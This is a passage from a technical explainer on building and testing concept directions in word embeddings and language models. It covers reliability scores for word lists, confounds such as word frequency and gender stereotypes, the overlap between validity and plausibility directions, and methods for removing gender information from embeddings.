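| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
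| Average (PairDir) | 0.169 |

The offset from "dense" to "delicate" is on average at right angles to the other seven offsets. Each word suits its pole, but they are poor opposites. The usual opposite of "dense" is "sparse", and of "delicate" perhaps "sturdy". The three highest-scoring pairs are forms of the same two adjectives, so their offsets tend to agree. Listing soft–hard twice would raise PairDir further without adding evidence that the list represents softness.

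The average can be turned into an estimate of how far a new list would move the direction. Suppose someone wrote another *n* pairs whose offsets were as parallel to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. If all offsets are scaled to length 1 and *r* is the PairDir score, the expected cosine between the two mean directions is about

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability grows with the number of questions. For eight pairs and *r* = 0.169, it gives a cosine of 0.62, so the two directions would be about 52 degrees apart. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 45 pairs. These estimates are optimistic because the forms of "soft" and "hard" contribute so much to the score.

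Other measures of parallelism have different baselines. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) describes the average cosine between each offset and the mean offset, and warns that it can be high for undesirable arrangements of vectors. This average is also inflated because the mean includes every offset. Eight unrelated offsets of equal length score about 0.35 on it, compared with 0 on PairDir.

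Parallel offsets don't show that the pairs are well matched. *Analogies minus analogy test* points out that mismatched pairs such as France–London and China–Ottawa may be roughly parallel simply because both run from a country to a city. Comparing the correct pairs with shuffled ones tests the pairing, and *Contrastive Loss* gives an AUC-based formula for measuring the difference.

Conversely, a low PairDir score does not necessarily mean that the words are bad. In the earlier example of four words paired in two ways, the original pairs have a PairDir of 1 and the swapped pairs have a PairDir of 0, although the mean direction is the same. A list may therefore score low only because its words are badly paired, which does not affect a direction computed from averages.

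### Replacing "delicate" by score

Boutyline and Johnston used the pair scores to improve the list. They replaced "delicate" with each of roughly 100,000 words, computed PairDir for each new pair and kept the 100 words with the highest scores. They then chose by hand the word that best described the intended dimension when contrasted with "dense".

Without the last step, the search could easily make the list worse. In an example in text2map's documentation that tests 100 random words against "dense", the highest-scoring words are "vomitous" (0.057), "doosras" (0.057), "lopper" (0.049) and "shinier" (0.048). "Womanhood" is also in the top ten. The example keeps the pair delicate–dense in the list while adding each candidate, so every new offset shares the word "dense" with an existing one. For an unrelated word with a vector of equal length, that overlap alone would produce a score of about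 0.5/8, or 0.06. The top scores are therefore no clear sign that these words are related to softness.

A search of the full vocabulary would find higher scores. But among 100,000 candidates, some will score well by luck, and the improved PairDir would overstate the new list's reliability. A word can also score well because it fits something else the pairs have in common. If writers associate softness with women, adding "womanhood" will make the offsets more parallel but the direction less specific to softness. PairDir cannot detect this because it only measures agreement among the chosen words.

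### A measure based on simulated documents

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) proposed another reliability measure, the anchor reliability coefficient (relco), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, which *Sociological Methodology* published in June 2026. Unlike PairDir, relco also works for one-sided lists and compound concepts.

The reliability coefficient is calculated from a set of simulated documents. The first contains only words from the list, and each later one contains fewer list words and more unrelated words. The program computes how similar each document is to the direction and fits a straight line to the results. The coefficient is the slope of this line.

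For a one-sided list, suppose five documents consist of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% list words and have similarities of 0.40, 0.32, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10. The slope is then 0.30, so replacing all the list words with unrelated words lowers the similarity by about 0.30. If the list words were no closer to the direction than unrelated words, the slope would be about zero. For a list with two poles, the documents range from words of one pole, through unrelated words, to words of the other pole.

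In each run, text2map's version splits the list at random, builds the direction from one half and fills the documents with the other, so no word tests a direction it helped build. By default, the program repeats this 100 times and averages the slopes. It also estimates each word's contribution from the drop in similarity when that word is the first to be replaced, so a researcher can find weak words without searching the vocabulary.

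The choice of unrelated words affects the result. For example, a list of emotion words will stand out more clearly against names of tools than against other words for mental states. The first version of the preprint *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric* drew the unrelated words at random, while the latest version refers more generally to non-anchor words. The text2map function lets the user supply them.

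Taylor and colleagues validated the measure on dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowd workers, and on social media posts annotated by experts. This gives some assurance that lists with a steep slope tend to be good. But a steep slope shows only that one half of the list predicts the other, so the wheels list with cars and trucks would easily pass.

*Bias Silhouette Analysis* evaluates how accurately and robustly a word list measures bias by comparing the list's scores on a biased embedding and an unbiased one. A list that gives both the same score would fail, even if its words agree well with each other. The method requires both embeddings, which are harder to obtain for a concept like fairness than for a known gender bias.

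### Directions in language models

Directions in language models also vary with the examples used. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", in two Llama 2 models and Google's Gemma 7B. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit it and 5,000 that did not. The researchers drew 1,000 of each kind at random, trained a logistic regression classifier on the model's internal vectors, and took the normal to its decision boundary as the direction. They repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

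They found enough variation to argue against relying on a single direction. They described each concept by a normal distribution, with the average of the 1,000 directions as its mean and a separate variance for each coordinate. Directions drawn from near the mean steered the models toward joyful film reviews better than a single classifier's normal vector did. The 1,000 directions probably vary less than directions from fresh sets of examples would. All the samples came from the same 10,000 descriptions, so any two samples shared some, and one model wrote all the descriptions to the same instructions.

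The Spearman–Brown formula describes how quickly this variation shrinks as examples are added. From the cosines that Scherbakov and colleagues measured between directions from separate sets of eight stories per pole, it predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches their result, and about 0.98 for 500 stories, slightly below the observed value of more than 0.99. In this respect, stories in a language model behave like word pairs in a fixed embedding. Each example contributes a little of the common direction and a lot that is specific to that example, and averaging reduces the specific part at a predictable rate.

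Researchers still build directions in language models from plain word lists. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute directions for pleasantness, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control), and use the first two to control a robot's face. For each pole, they average the vectors of the 50 most extreme words in a large dictionary of rated words, taking the vectors from the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. Many earlier lists had only three to ten words per pole.

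Liu and colleagues could only use words that each model stores as a single token, so the word list varied between models even though the procedure was the same. Across six models, the correlations ranged from .76 to .84 for pleasantness, .65 to .83 for arousal, and .57 to .71 for dominance. These differences combine the effects of changing the model and changing the words.

Using more examples reduces only the effect of random variation between samples. Van der Ben and colleagues got a much worse arousal direction from Apertus's stories than from Gemma's. More stories from Apertus would have made that direction more stable, but not necessarily closer to what people mean by arousal.

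## Whether a direction carries the intended concept or a correlated one

If every dangerous animal on a word list is also large, size becomes part of the direction, and adding more large, dangerous animals does not remove it. Size is then a *confound*, a second property that varies with the intended one in the word list.

### Danger and size in two dimensions

An invented embedding with two coordinates shows how a direction can carry a correlated concept. The first coordinate measures how dangerous an animal is, and the second measures how large it is. A researcher who sees only unlabelled numbers subtracts the mean vector of some safe animals from the mean vector of some dangerous ones.

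| Word list | Dangerous | Safe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | tiger (0.9, 0.8), wolf (0.8, 0.5), shark (0.9, 0.9) | rabbit (0.1, 0.2), hamster (0.1, 0), sparrow (0, 0.1) | (0.80, 0.63) |
| Eight animals | the same three and scorpion (0.9, 0) | the same three and cow (0.1, 0.8) | (0.80, 0.275) |

A pure danger direction would be (1, 0). The direction from the list of six gives size almost as much weight as danger, because the dangerous animals on the list are also much larger than the safe ones. An elephant at (0.3, 1.0) therefore projects to 0.86, higher than a viper at (0.9, 0.1), which projects to 0.77. Adding a small dangerous animal and a large safe one to the list reverses the order, with the elephant at 0.61 and the viper at 0.88. The direction still includes some size, which would disappear only if the dangerous and safe animals had the same average size.

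The usual checks would not detect this error. The six animals' projections correlate with the danger coordinate at 0.99. Pairing tiger with rabbit, wolf with hamster and shark with sparrow gives a PairDir score of 0.997, so the offsets are nearly parallel. Adding the pair scorpion–cow lowers PairDir to 0.56, and the new pair scores 0.12. Someone who dropped low-scoring pairs to improve the list would therefore remove the only pair that corrects the error.

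### Gender by definition and gender by stereotype

Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers list words that are gendered by definition and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". Each list had 50 female and 50 male words. The researchers then used each word pair to sort the words in both lists by gender.

| Pair | Correct, by definition | Correct, by stereotype |
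|---|---|---|
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

The she–he direction sorted the definitional and stereotyped words about equally well, with a gap of three percentage points, or three words. It therefore captured more than gender by definition, because a direction that captured only that would sort the stereotyped words no better than chance. Mary–John did better on stereotypes than on definitions. Names may have this effect because texts that mention Mary contain more information about what women do than about which words apply only to women.

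The result matters for precision, the share of selected words that have the intended property. Suppose the she–he direction is equally accurate for both genders. It would then select 46 of the crowd's 50 words that are female by definition and about 44 of the 50 that are female by stereotype, so only about half of the selected words would be female by definition. A representation is *complete* if it carries all of a concept and *exclusive* if it carries nothing else. She–he is therefore fairly complete for gender in the dictionary sense but far from exclusive.

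Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the high scores a success because they indicate that the pairs match people's intuitive notion of gender. That is reasonable for a study of stereotypes, which needs a direction that responds to "sewing", but the same direction would be a poor test of whether a word refers to women.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use the embedding to separate words that are gendered by definition from neutral ones. The direction that separates these two groups is different from the she–he direction.

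Gender can also enter a direction built from words for something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the offset softball − football. Near the softball end were "pitcher", as one would expect, but also "bookkeeper", "receptionist" and "waitress". To find out how much of this came from gender, they removed the gender component from two word vectors *w* and *v*, both of length 1, and measured how much of the similarity disappeared:

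β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of the two vectors perpendicular to the gender direction. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", 35% for "waitress", and practically none (−1%) for "pitcher". The softball end of the scale therefore partly measured femininity, even though the word list contained only the names of two sports.

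### Word frequency

How often a word occurs affects its vector but has little to do with its meaning. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) works out how this affects the word embedding association test. Suppose a neutral word has an inner product of 6 with both "she" and "he". If its vector has length 2 and the vectors for "she" and "he" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 6/8 = 0.75 and 6/10 = 0.60. The test compares cosines, so the neutral word appears female.

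In skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, the squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, in an embedding that reproduces the corpus statistics exactly, a neutral word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They expected this to cause little trouble for gender because they assumed that words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora.

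That assumption fails for the pronouns, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the 2021 English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings on this corpus and scored its vocabulary for gender bias using eight female and eight male words. Frequent words tended to score as male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words as female with GloVe.

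Frequent words might have come out male because they really do occur in more masculine contexts in Wikipedia. To rule that out, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in the corpus five times and trained new embeddings on the results. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, and with it any real gender association. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still came out strongly male. Only about 5% of the vocabulary is that frequent, but it presumably includes many of the everyday words used in studies of stereotypes.

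*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports an experiment that made one of two context words rarer without changing which words it tended to occur with. Scores for gender, ethnicity and affluence shifted substantially. With FastText embeddings, every word scored as female once "he" was rare enough.

Valentini and colleagues recommend a score without embeddings, which compares how often a word *x* occurs near the female words A and near the male words B:

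score = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

It leaned slightly toward male but showed no clear dependence on frequency. But counting is also confounded, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times as common as "male quarterback". Direct counts would therefore make nurses seem more male than quarterbacks, whereas in the embedding "nurse" is closer to "female".

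The frequency effect can produce a convincing but false result. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all areas, continued its training on each area's tweets, and used the association test to compare Black and white names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Areas with a higher anti-Black score also had more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of 0.23. The coefficient was still 0.22 after they controlled for poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region.

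It fell to 0.06, which is not significantly different from zero, when they controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones. Positive words are more frequent than negative words in ordinary language, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so they end up closer to unpleasant words, and the score was mostly a noisy measure of how rare the names were.

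Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had *lower* anti-Black scores, which had been one warning sign. The explanation is less convincing for residential segregation, another outcome, because its coefficient was −0.12 with both the standard controls and the control for name frequency, although it lost statistical significance with the latter.

### Several senses, and lists that contain the conclusion

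A list word's unrelated senses also affect the direction, as in the earlier example of "queen". The words being measured can be ambiguous too. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that refer only to animals or only to food, then tested them on words like "chicken" and "turkey", which refer to both. They expected the classifiers to find both properties, but the classifiers labeled words used mainly for animals as animals and words used mainly for food as food. A direction may therefore place a word according to its most common sense rather than the sense the researcher had in mind.

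Researchers can also introduce the confound through the words they choose for the list. Among the published lists that Antoniak and Mimno collected, one for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum", and one for ugliness contains "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". A study that uses the first list to test whether a corpus associates women with housework will partly measure how close "mum" is to "woman", so it can find the association even in a corpus where men do all the cleaning. Antoniak and Mimno warn that crowdsourcing can build popular stereotypes into a list in this way.

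### Unequal poles

Subtracting one pole from the other treats both as equally informative, but they may not be. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested this in three embeddings, using directions that run from European to sub-Saharan African names. The name lists came from a companion study, *Anchoring race*, where they correlated with human ratings more strongly than the other lists compared. The test items were 180 everyday words that five raters had on average judged to be racially neutral, although the raters hardly agreed with one another.

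If the two poles were symmetrical, neutral words should fall on both sides of zero. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of them fell on the white side. The average shift was much smaller in Google News and in South African news. *Whose Centre Holds?* interprets the shift as a sign that the writers of these texts take whiteness for granted as the norm and so mention it less.

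Part of the shift may come from the component that almost all word vectors share. Word frequency also contributed. With rare neutral words, the shift nearly disappeared in South African news, became a modest shift toward the Black pole in Google News, and remained in the Wikipedia embedding. A constant shift makes zero a misleading boundary between the groups but doesn't change the order of the words.

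A second asymmetry, in how much the similarities to each pole vary, does affect the order. Suppose that three words have similarities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 to pole A, and of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18 to pole B. Subtracting gives −0.10, 0.08 and 0.32, the same order as the similarities to pole A. The scale has two named ends but measures little more than closeness to pole A. *Whose Centre Holds?* found that the pole with the more variable similarities dominated the score in 87% of its comparisons.

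This is largely a matter of arithmetic. If a score is the difference between two similarities with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the shares of its variance that each similarity predicts differ by

R²_A − R²_B = (1 − ρ²)(σ_A² − σ_B²) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the score. The more variable pole therefore always predicts more, whatever the concept is. The finding is still useful as a check, because it tells a researcher which pole a scale mainly measures. In Google News this was the Black pole, and in South African news the white one.

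### Validity and plausibility in language models

A confound can also lie in the model rather than in the word list. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied validity and plausibility, which logicians keep strictly apart. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi and colleagues call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world.

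They wrote 1,280 arguments of this kind, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, covering all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. Ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families judged whether each argument was valid. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without reasoning first:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments judged correctly | 100% | 61% |
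| Invalid arguments judged correctly | 68% | 98% |

The model did well when truth and validity gave the same answer and much worse when they conflicted, and people make the same kind of mistake.

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction as the difference between the mean internal vectors of arguments the model classified as valid and those it classified as invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. Directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions, harmless versus harmful and broader versus narrower terms, had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

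The classes came from the model's own answers, which reintroduced a confound that the balanced set of arguments was meant to exclude. With four groups of equal size, the error rates in the table imply that about 68% of the arguments the model classified as valid had true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it classified as invalid. That imbalance alone would tilt the validity direction toward plausibility.

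However, class imbalance cannot be the main cause of the overlap between the directions. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of them made far fewer such errors, so the two classes were nearly balanced. Yet the overlap was not significantly smaller across the ten models. It must therefore come largely from how the models represent the two concepts. The controls don't exclude the possibility that both directions share a component for accepting a statement as correct.

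The overlap affects the models' judgements. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's internal vectors changed its judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this worked for more than 75% of the examples in at least one layer. Models with a larger overlap also tended to confuse the two more often. But the step-by-step results show that a model can answer correctly despite the overlap.

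Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the training texts are responsible. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so the texts contain few arguments with only one of these properties. If so, the corpus has the same defect as the list of six animals. The defect is harder to correct in the corpus because the model has already learned from it, whereas a researcher can add a scorpion and a cow to a word list.

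### Balancing, subtracting and testing with contrast cases

The most direct remedy is a list in which the confound is equally common in both poles, as in the example with the scorpion and the cow. If the confound is frequency, this means choosing words that are about equally common. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, "girl" and "boy" occur 142,000 and 124,000 times, so they are much better matched in frequency than "she" and "he". However, pronouns have fewer unrelated senses than "girl" and "boy", which is one reason Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred them.

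When no balanced list is available, a researcher can build a direction for the confound and subtract it, but this works only if that direction doesn't also contain the intended concept. In the animal example, the size direction built from {tiger, shark, elephant} and {rabbit, hamster, sparrow} is (0.63, 0.80), which has a large danger component. Removing it from the danger direction of the six-animal list leaves (0.18, −0.15). Projecting onto this new direction ranks the viper above the elephant, as intended, but it also gives large animals lower scores. The shark's projection is only 0.15, compared with 0.64 for the viper and 0.08 for the hamster.

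A regression on both properties at once avoids this problem. It models each word vector as a constant vector, plus a second vector if the animal is dangerous and a third if it is large. For the eight animals, with tiger, wolf, shark and cow labelled as large, the danger vector is (0.80, −0.08), which is much closer to (1, 0) than the difference of means is. With the original six animals, the regression has no unique answer because every dangerous animal is large and every safe one is small. A statistical correction therefore needs a few examples that have one property without the other.

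*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) uses this method to estimate directions for 256 visual concepts, such as red and round, from photographs of objects. The root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of directions was .171 when they were estimated as differences of group means and .111 when they were estimated by regression on the same image vectors. The difference came from concepts that occur together in the photographs, and most of the remaining .111 came from overlap in the space itself. Zhou and Gerych reduced this overlap by training a small network to make the directions more nearly perpendicular, which lowered the cosine to .057, about what one would expect from random directions in 256 dimensions.

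However, the cleaner directions were worse at detecting their own concepts in new photographs, with an AUC of .868 compared with .907 for the group means. If most apples in a collection are red, redness helps to find apples, so a direction that excludes it loses useful evidence. The confounded direction therefore has an advantage on a test where the confound accompanies the concept as often as it does in the training examples.

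Sometimes the confound affects only some words. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to remove gender from words like "doctor" but not from "king". They built one direction from pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as man–woman, and another from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife. They removed the gender component only from words that had a larger inner product with the stereotyped direction than with the definitional one. Of the strongly gendered analogies, this preserved 94.9% of the appropriate ones and 36.7% of the biased ones. Using Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of words to leave unchanged preserved 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the biased ones. That list included "wolf cub" but not "godfather".

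Contrast cases can test a direction produced by any method. These are examples, kept out of the word list, that have either the concept or the suspected confound but not both. Sommerauer and Fokkens used such cases for danger as well as for wheels. Their classifiers correctly labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and zebra as not dangerous, which neither size nor being an animal can explain. A small neural network also correctly classified an imitation pistol as not dangerous. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of dangerous things found, was 0.86 on a set with many contrast cases and 0.88 on the full set.

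Their word lists for colour and material lacked such cases. The classifiers seemed to do well on "is black" and "is made of wood", with F1 scores of about 0.75 and 0.84, although Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that text contains too little information about either. But many of the black things on the list were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food, the same problem as in their first list for wheels.

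All these remedies require someone to think of the confound first. Van Loon and colleagues had controlled for everything that social scientists normally control for, which did not include name frequency. Zhou and Gerych's regression accounts only for the 256 concepts in its dictionary. The corrected list of eight animals still has a confound, since the tiger, wolf, shark and scorpion all hunt, while the rabbit, hamster, sparrow and cow live mainly on plants. Its danger direction may partly measure whether an animal is a predator. A hippopotamus would be a good test because it eats grass but kills people. Other properties would need their own test cases, however, and philosophers have argued that no finite set of examples can rule out every alternative.

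## Whether one direction is enough for a concept

A direction can be incomplete as well as confounded. Researchers test for incompleteness by removing the direction from every vector and checking whether a classifier can still recover the concept from what remains, a test that Love − Hate failed.

### The removal test

For a direction *g* of length 1, removal changes a word vector *w* to

w′ = w − (w · g) g

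Since *w* · *g* is the word's projection, the formula subtracts the part of *w* that lies along *g*. With the gender direction in the earlier two-dimensional example, nurse moves from (1, 3) to (2, 2) and carpenter from (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5). Both now have a projection of 0, as every word does after the subtraction.

In a space of 300 dimensions, the other 299 stay as they were, so the similarity of two words *w* and *v* changes little:

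w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, an inner product of 0.50, and projections of 0.2 each onto a direction *g*. Removing the *g* component from both vectors lowers their inner product only to 0.46. If *g* is the direction she − he, neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but the two are still close to each other.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remains in embeddings after treatments meant to remove it. They used the word2vec embedding from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed their gender direction, and a 2018 version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and gave every other word a bias score, which was its projection onto he − she in an untreated embedding.

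In the first test, a clustering program divided the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups of nearby points, without using the bias scores. In the second, a non-linear classifier was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and predicted the gender of the other 4,000. The last two tests correlated each word's original bias with the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

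| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | .741 | .686 | .773 | .736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | .747 | .606 | .820 | .792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information was still there. However, these two tests used only the most strongly biased words. The most male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words have similar vectors for reasons other than gender, so part of what the classifier recovered may have been subject matter. Gonen and Goldberg still consider this a problem, because a program that screens job applications could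 favour men by relying on such words.

### What removal was meant to achieve

Bolukbasi and colleagues had the narrower goal of making neutral words equally close to both words of a gendered pair. Gonen and Goldberg agree that the method removes the gender direction perfectly, but they object that the direction measures a word's association with gender without determining it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removal can achieve more than Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown. In an embedding that reproduces the corpus statistics exactly, a word *w* is equally associated with *x* and *y* if w · (x − y) = 0. Removing the offset x − y makes this true for every word, as if the embedding had been trained on a corpus without the bias. The proof requires removing every offset on the list and keeping the vectors at their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the offsets'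 first principal component and changed the vectors' lengths.

The guarantee covers only the pairs on the list. Removing woman − man may still leave a word closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman", because the offset between those two words need not be parallel to woman − man. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a reason the words still clustered by gender.

### Removing more than one direction

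*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) finds gender directions automatically. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes each vector's component along the classifier's normal, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than chance. On the 15,000 most biased words in a GloVe embedding, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing the offsets of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs instead left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

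In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) achieved the same result by removing only one direction, the difference between the mean male and mean female vectors. Linear accuracy fell to 50.6%, a drop that took the repeated method 14 rounds. The repeated method's classifiers choose their directions mainly from words near the boundary between the groups, so each removal can leave most of the two groups separated.

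The extra rounds also did more damage, changing 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 8 for the single step. They raised the embedding's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from .373 to .489, but removing 34 random directions after the single step gave .478 on average. Most of the gain therefore came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender.

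The number of rounds is thus a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. The success of the single step also doesn't show that gender is one-dimensional. Whatever the concept, removing a difference of means stops linear classifiers from separating the two groups of words used to compute it, but other patterns may remain. For example, if the male words lie at 3 and −3 on some coordinate and the female words at 1 and −1, both means are 0, but the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly.

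A small neural network can use such patterns, and it still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after the single step and 85.0% after the 35 rounds. A different non-linear classifier, the kind Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance after the 35 rounds. Whether any gender information appears to remain therefore depends on the classifier used to test for it.

Later methods address different parts of this problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers with neural networks and moves each vector along the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest. LEACE (2023) uses the covariance of the vectors to remove linear information in one step. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the data used to compute the transformation.

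### Reading a concept is easier than removing it

A direction can contain enough information to identify a concept even when the rest of the vector does too. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* therefore measures both *retention*, a classifier's accuracy when given only the direction, and *leakage*, its accuracy after the direction is removed. The test data were BERT's vectors for short biographies of men and women. A classifier given the whole vector identified gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

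The direction from logistic regression had a retention of 99.3%, but its leakage was 98.7%, so removing it made almost no difference. LEACE had the same retention and a leakage of 58.6%. The vectors contain the same information about gender several times over, and testing a direction's accuracy does not show which copy it uses. LEACE's leakage was above chance because the test used new biographies, which its guarantee does not cover. Its leakage rose to 68.5% in a version of BERT trained further to predict professions.

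A direction in a language model may not contain everything about the concept that the model uses. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested this on GPT-J, a model from 2021, by taking two sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" and swapping only the part of their internal vectors that lies along the direction. If the direction contains everything about the concept that the model uses, the predictions for the two sentences should swap as well.

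The offset she − he and the normal vectors of ordinary classifiers did badly on this test. A direction that Fabien optimised for the exchange did well, even when trained on English sentences and tested on French ones. But in a later note, Fabien reported that the method worked much less well on web text with swapped pronouns and names. Removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well there. Removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

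### Scales, categories, hierarchies and cycles

These experiments treat gender as a label with two or three values. Other concepts are structured differently, and some seem to need a different geometric representation.

| Kind of concept | Example | What the representation has to provide | Simplest suitable shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale between opposites | size | an order | a direction |
| Category | animal | a boundary between members and non-members | a direction with a threshold, or a region |
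| Hierarchy | dog, mammal, animal | membership at every level | several directions |
| Cycle | days of the week | an order that returns to its start | a closed curve |

A cycle is the clearest case in which one direction fails. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the right-hand end, their projections onto the horizontal axis are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Six of the days coincide in pairs. Another direction could separate them, but no single direction can keep all seven in order and also place Sunday next to Monday, as the circle does in two dimensions.

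A relation between words may not have a common direction, which is one possible reason thing⇒part failed in Park and colleagues' experiment.

### Membership needs a threshold

A direction gives every word a position, but deciding which words name animals also requires a threshold. The choice of threshold matters more than tests on balanced data suggest. In *On the Learnability of Concepts*, Sutton and Cristianini (2020) defined a concept as a list of words and trained a linear classifier on half of the list to recognise the other half. They used ten lists compiled by psychologists, such as 54 words about family and 492 for negative emotions. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was between 88% and 94%, compared with an average of 50% for random lists.

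Half the test words were on the word list, but a much smaller share of a whole vocabulary would be. For negative emotions, the classifier accepted 91.3% of the listed words and 8.5% of the others. At the same rates, in a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it would accept about 450 listed words and 8,500 others, so only about one accepted word in twenty would be on the list. A higher threshold would exclude many of the wrong words but also some of the listed ones.

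Scores along a direction also have no upper limit. This suits size, because nothing is too large to count as large, but for a category it means that extreme members can score higher than typical ones. For example, if "sparrow" scores 5, "ostrich" 6 and "plumage" 7 on a direction from other words to birds, the ostrich outranks the sparrow, and the highest score goes to a word that is not a bird. Scoring words by their closeness to the average of the bird vectors would avoid this if typical members lie near the centre of a category, as prototype theory suggests.

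Sasano and Korhonen (2020), in *Investigating Word-Class Distributions in Word Vector Spaces*, compared these scoring methods on 109 WordNet categories. Each method learned from 200 members of a category and ranked a new member among 999 words from other categories. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the new member always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For eight categories, they also compared the scores with ratings from 1975, in which 209 students judged, for instance, how good an example of furniture a chair or a stove is.

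| Score | Finding new members (mean reciprocal rank) | Agreement with typicality ratings (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the mean of the members | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cosine with the offset from non-members to members | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Linear classifier | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Non-linear classifier | 0.24 | 0.28 |

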